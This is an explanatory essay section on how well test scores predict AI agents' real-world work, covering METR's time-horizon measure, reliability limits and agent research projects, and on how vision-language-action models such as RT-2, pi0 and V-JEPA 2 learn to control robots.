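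## Models at work on computers and in robots

Language models now do enough real work that researchers can check how well test scores predict what the models can do outside tests. For computer work, developers connect a model to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue until the task is done. They call the combination an agent. For physical work, they train a model further to control a robot.

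### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of agents is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task, usually in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An agent then attempts the same task six times. After more than a hundred tasks, METR fits a curve to the results:

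$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

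GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR considers values above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable, so the figure of "at least 16 hours" for the later Claude Mythos Preview is only a rough lower limit.

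METR added longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 has a firmer basis, despite its wide interval.

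The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

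### Succeeding half the time

In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success "does not address reliable performance". METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 4 hours, then *k* is 1 in the formula above, and the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. A 99% success rate requires odds of 99 to 1, so the task can take a person only about ten minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure a 99% horizon.

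GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them. But if she gives ten tasks to a model that is 80% reliable on them, she should expect about two bad results and may not know which two. A program finds the failures in METR's tests, but in an office someone has to look for them, and checking a day's programming can take hours.

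Real work also differs from METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences. In METR's tasks, a program can score every task, the agent deals with nobody else, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR adds that its completion times for humans are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

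Naam compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's results were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows the field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's professionals did. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, the projections are still three to four times as long as the figures for real work. Researchers may also give harder tasks to better models, which would make the models look worse.

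Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of ability.

### Two research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

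Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, specialised chips for experiments and full internet access. The papers' original authors then reviewed each agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 researchers' collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

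But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. Both papers were also too long for the conference to consider. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

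The agents' own reviews had identified many of the same faults. Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model for review, and in fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the flawed design. Students do this too, but a student who could do that much engineering alone in six days would be very unusual, and her supervisor would probably expect better judgement from her.

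Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all of the same failures occurred. They haven't yet tested newer models.

METR's November update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may be closing, since Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

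Agents can also run out of useful ideas on problems with an exact score. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each trying to improve a recent record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best model improved the record by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1%, so the same gain would have cost them roughly $3,750.

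Yet agents can be very useful when people direct them. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of help from AI. Human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence. Naam also cites two economists who think faster spending explains much of the acceleration.

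This evidence supports step 4 for much of computer work, if the step is only about results. The evidence is weaker for choosing what to work on and recognising when to start again. A likely reason is that post-training favours tasks that are easy to mark.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so in his account these skills are highly developed and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people aren't very good at it.

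The paradox doesn't apply to all movement. Factory robots have welded and placed parts faster than people for decades, as long as every part arrives in the same position. Robots have trouble when their surroundings change, as in a kitchen.

A shortage of data is another possible explanation. Ten trillion tokens of text would take a person about 500 million hours to read. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, a robot model trained on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, which the company described as the largest collection anyone had used for such a model. That is less than two years of a person's waking life. If data is the main problem, robots should improve a great deal as companies record more movement.

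### How a language model comes to move a robot

A vision-language-action model is a pretrained model that developers have trained further so that it outputs movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows the basic method:

1. Start with a pretrained multimodal model.
2. Record people operating robots by remote control, and store the camera images, the instruction and the movements.
3. Turn each movement into tokens. RT-2 uses eight, which say whether to stop, how far to move the hand in three directions, how far to turn it in three directions and how far to close the gripper.
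4. Train the model to predict these tokens from the image and the instruction, as it would predict words.

Each of the seven movement tokens has 256 possible values. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, each value covers a little less than a millimetre. When someone tells the robot to put a glass in the sink, the model takes in the camera image, outputs eight tokens, and repeats this with a new image after the hand has moved.

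This is slow. The largest version of RT-2 made between one and three decisions a second, and a glass that slides off a 90-centimetre worktop hits the floor after 0.43 seconds. π0 therefore produces 50 movements at once, using an extra component that turns random numbers into a smooth motion. For a recorded motion *A*, random numbers *ε* and a mixing level *τ* between 0 and 1, training minimises

$$\big\lVert\, v\big(\tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon,\; o\big) - (A - \varepsilon) \,\big\rVert^2$$

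where *o* is the camera image, the instruction and the position of the robot's joints, and *v* is the component's output. The component thus learns which way to adjust a half-random motion to make it more like a real one. The robot moves smoothly as a result, but a fast one carries out half a second of movement before the model uses a new image.

### What carries over from language

Planning carries over well. In a 2022 experiment called SayCan, Google researchers used PaLM, a text-only model, to choose among skills that a robot had already learned. For each skill they multiplied two probabilities,

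$$p(\text{skill helps with the request}) \times p(\text{skill works here})$$

and the robot used the skill with the highest product. PaLM supplied the first probability, and a component trained on robot data supplied the second. If someone said they had spilled a drink, PaLM gave a high probability to finding a sponge. Over 101 requests, the system chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. PaLM had learned from text what a spill calls for, but it contributed nothing to the movements of the arm.

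Robot models can also use names and categories learned in pretraining. RT-2 could pick up a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal, although no robot recording had taught it what "extinct" means. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, a version with 5 billion weights that learned from robot recordings alone succeeded 9% of the time, while a version of the same size that started from a pretrained model succeeded 42% of the time. The pretrained model had learned from images as well as text, so the improvement can't be attributed to language alone.

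RT-2's developers reported that pretraining helped the robot apply its movements to new objects but gave it no new movements. If the model was trained on robot recordings that include no wiping, it can explain how to wipe a table but cannot do it.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from 2025, was trained on much more varied data, including about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in around 100 homes and data from other robots and the web. In homes it had never seen, the robot could put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. In the company's tests, a model trained on recordings from about 100 places did nearly as well in a new place as one that had trained there. Removing the web data made little clear difference to the household tasks overall, but it made the robot worse at finding kinds of objects that were missing from the robot recordings. This fits the RT-2 result, since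 web data mostly taught the robot what things are.

The company ran those tests itself. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried one of its openly released models, a version of π0, more than 300 times in their own laboratory. It completed 42% of a task on average. It often began sensibly and then stopped moving, and its success depended on how they worded the instruction. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team started from π0.5 and scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Robots have probably improved since then, but these scores were far below what most adults would get in an unfamiliar kitchen.

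Force, touch and timing are the hardest things to learn from web data. Most of these robots rely on cameras and the position of their joints, so when the gripper hides the stem of a wine glass, the model has little information about how hard it is squeezing. When text-only models rate words, their ratings match people's less closely for movement than for abstract features. A robot needs even more specific knowledge of movement, such as when to loosen its grip as the glass touches the shelf.

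Robots can learn some of this by practising. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a later model, π*0.6, improved by learning from its own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, it more than doubled the number of jobs done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

The movement training can even damage what the model learned from language. In 2025 Physical Intelligence's researchers found that adding a new movement component and training everything together made a robot worse at following instructions. They got better results when they stopped the new component's errors from changing the pretrained weights. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of step 4, on which a language model would already have learned skilled movement.

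### Learning from video and action

Yann LeCun argues that children get most of their data through their eyes, and he wants to start from video instead of text. His design, JEPA, compresses its input into a more abstract representation and predicts the next representation rather than every word or pixel, leaving out details such as the exact ripple of a curtain. According to Transformer, LeCun is betting both on world models, which learn from observation how things behave and can therefore predict what an action will do, and on learning by acting and seeing the consequences. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build systems that plan by predicting the effects of actions, eventually for office work as well as for robots.

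Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, tests part of this idea. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and then from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To act, it compares possible movements *a* and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \big\lVert P(z, a) - z_{\text{goal}} \big\rVert$$

where *z* represents the current camera image, *P* predicts the representation after the movement, and *z*₍goal₎ represents a picture of the desired result. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model, managed 15% and 10%.

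This is good evidence that a system can acquire some physical skill with very little robot data and no language. It doesn't show that video is a better starting point than language, because Octo is not built on a large pretrained language model. The tasks were simple, and the longer ones needed pictures of intermediate steps as well as the end goal. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

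Defenders of language models can reply that the models keep getting better. Transformer finds little hard evidence that the gains from scaling will soon stop, and points out that language models may reach human-level ability before any of the alternatives is ready. Advocates of world models suspect that language models fail at long tasks because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect. The rise in METR's horizon from minutes to hours since 2023 makes that explanation less convincing for software. The rise is much less relevant to robots in kitchens, which can't undo a broken glass and try again.

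Developers may also merge the two approaches by adding a model's knowledge of language to a system that learned from video, but they would still need recordings of robots. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video and still needed the 62 hours with a robot arm, because ordinary video shows how things move but not which motor commands caused the movement.
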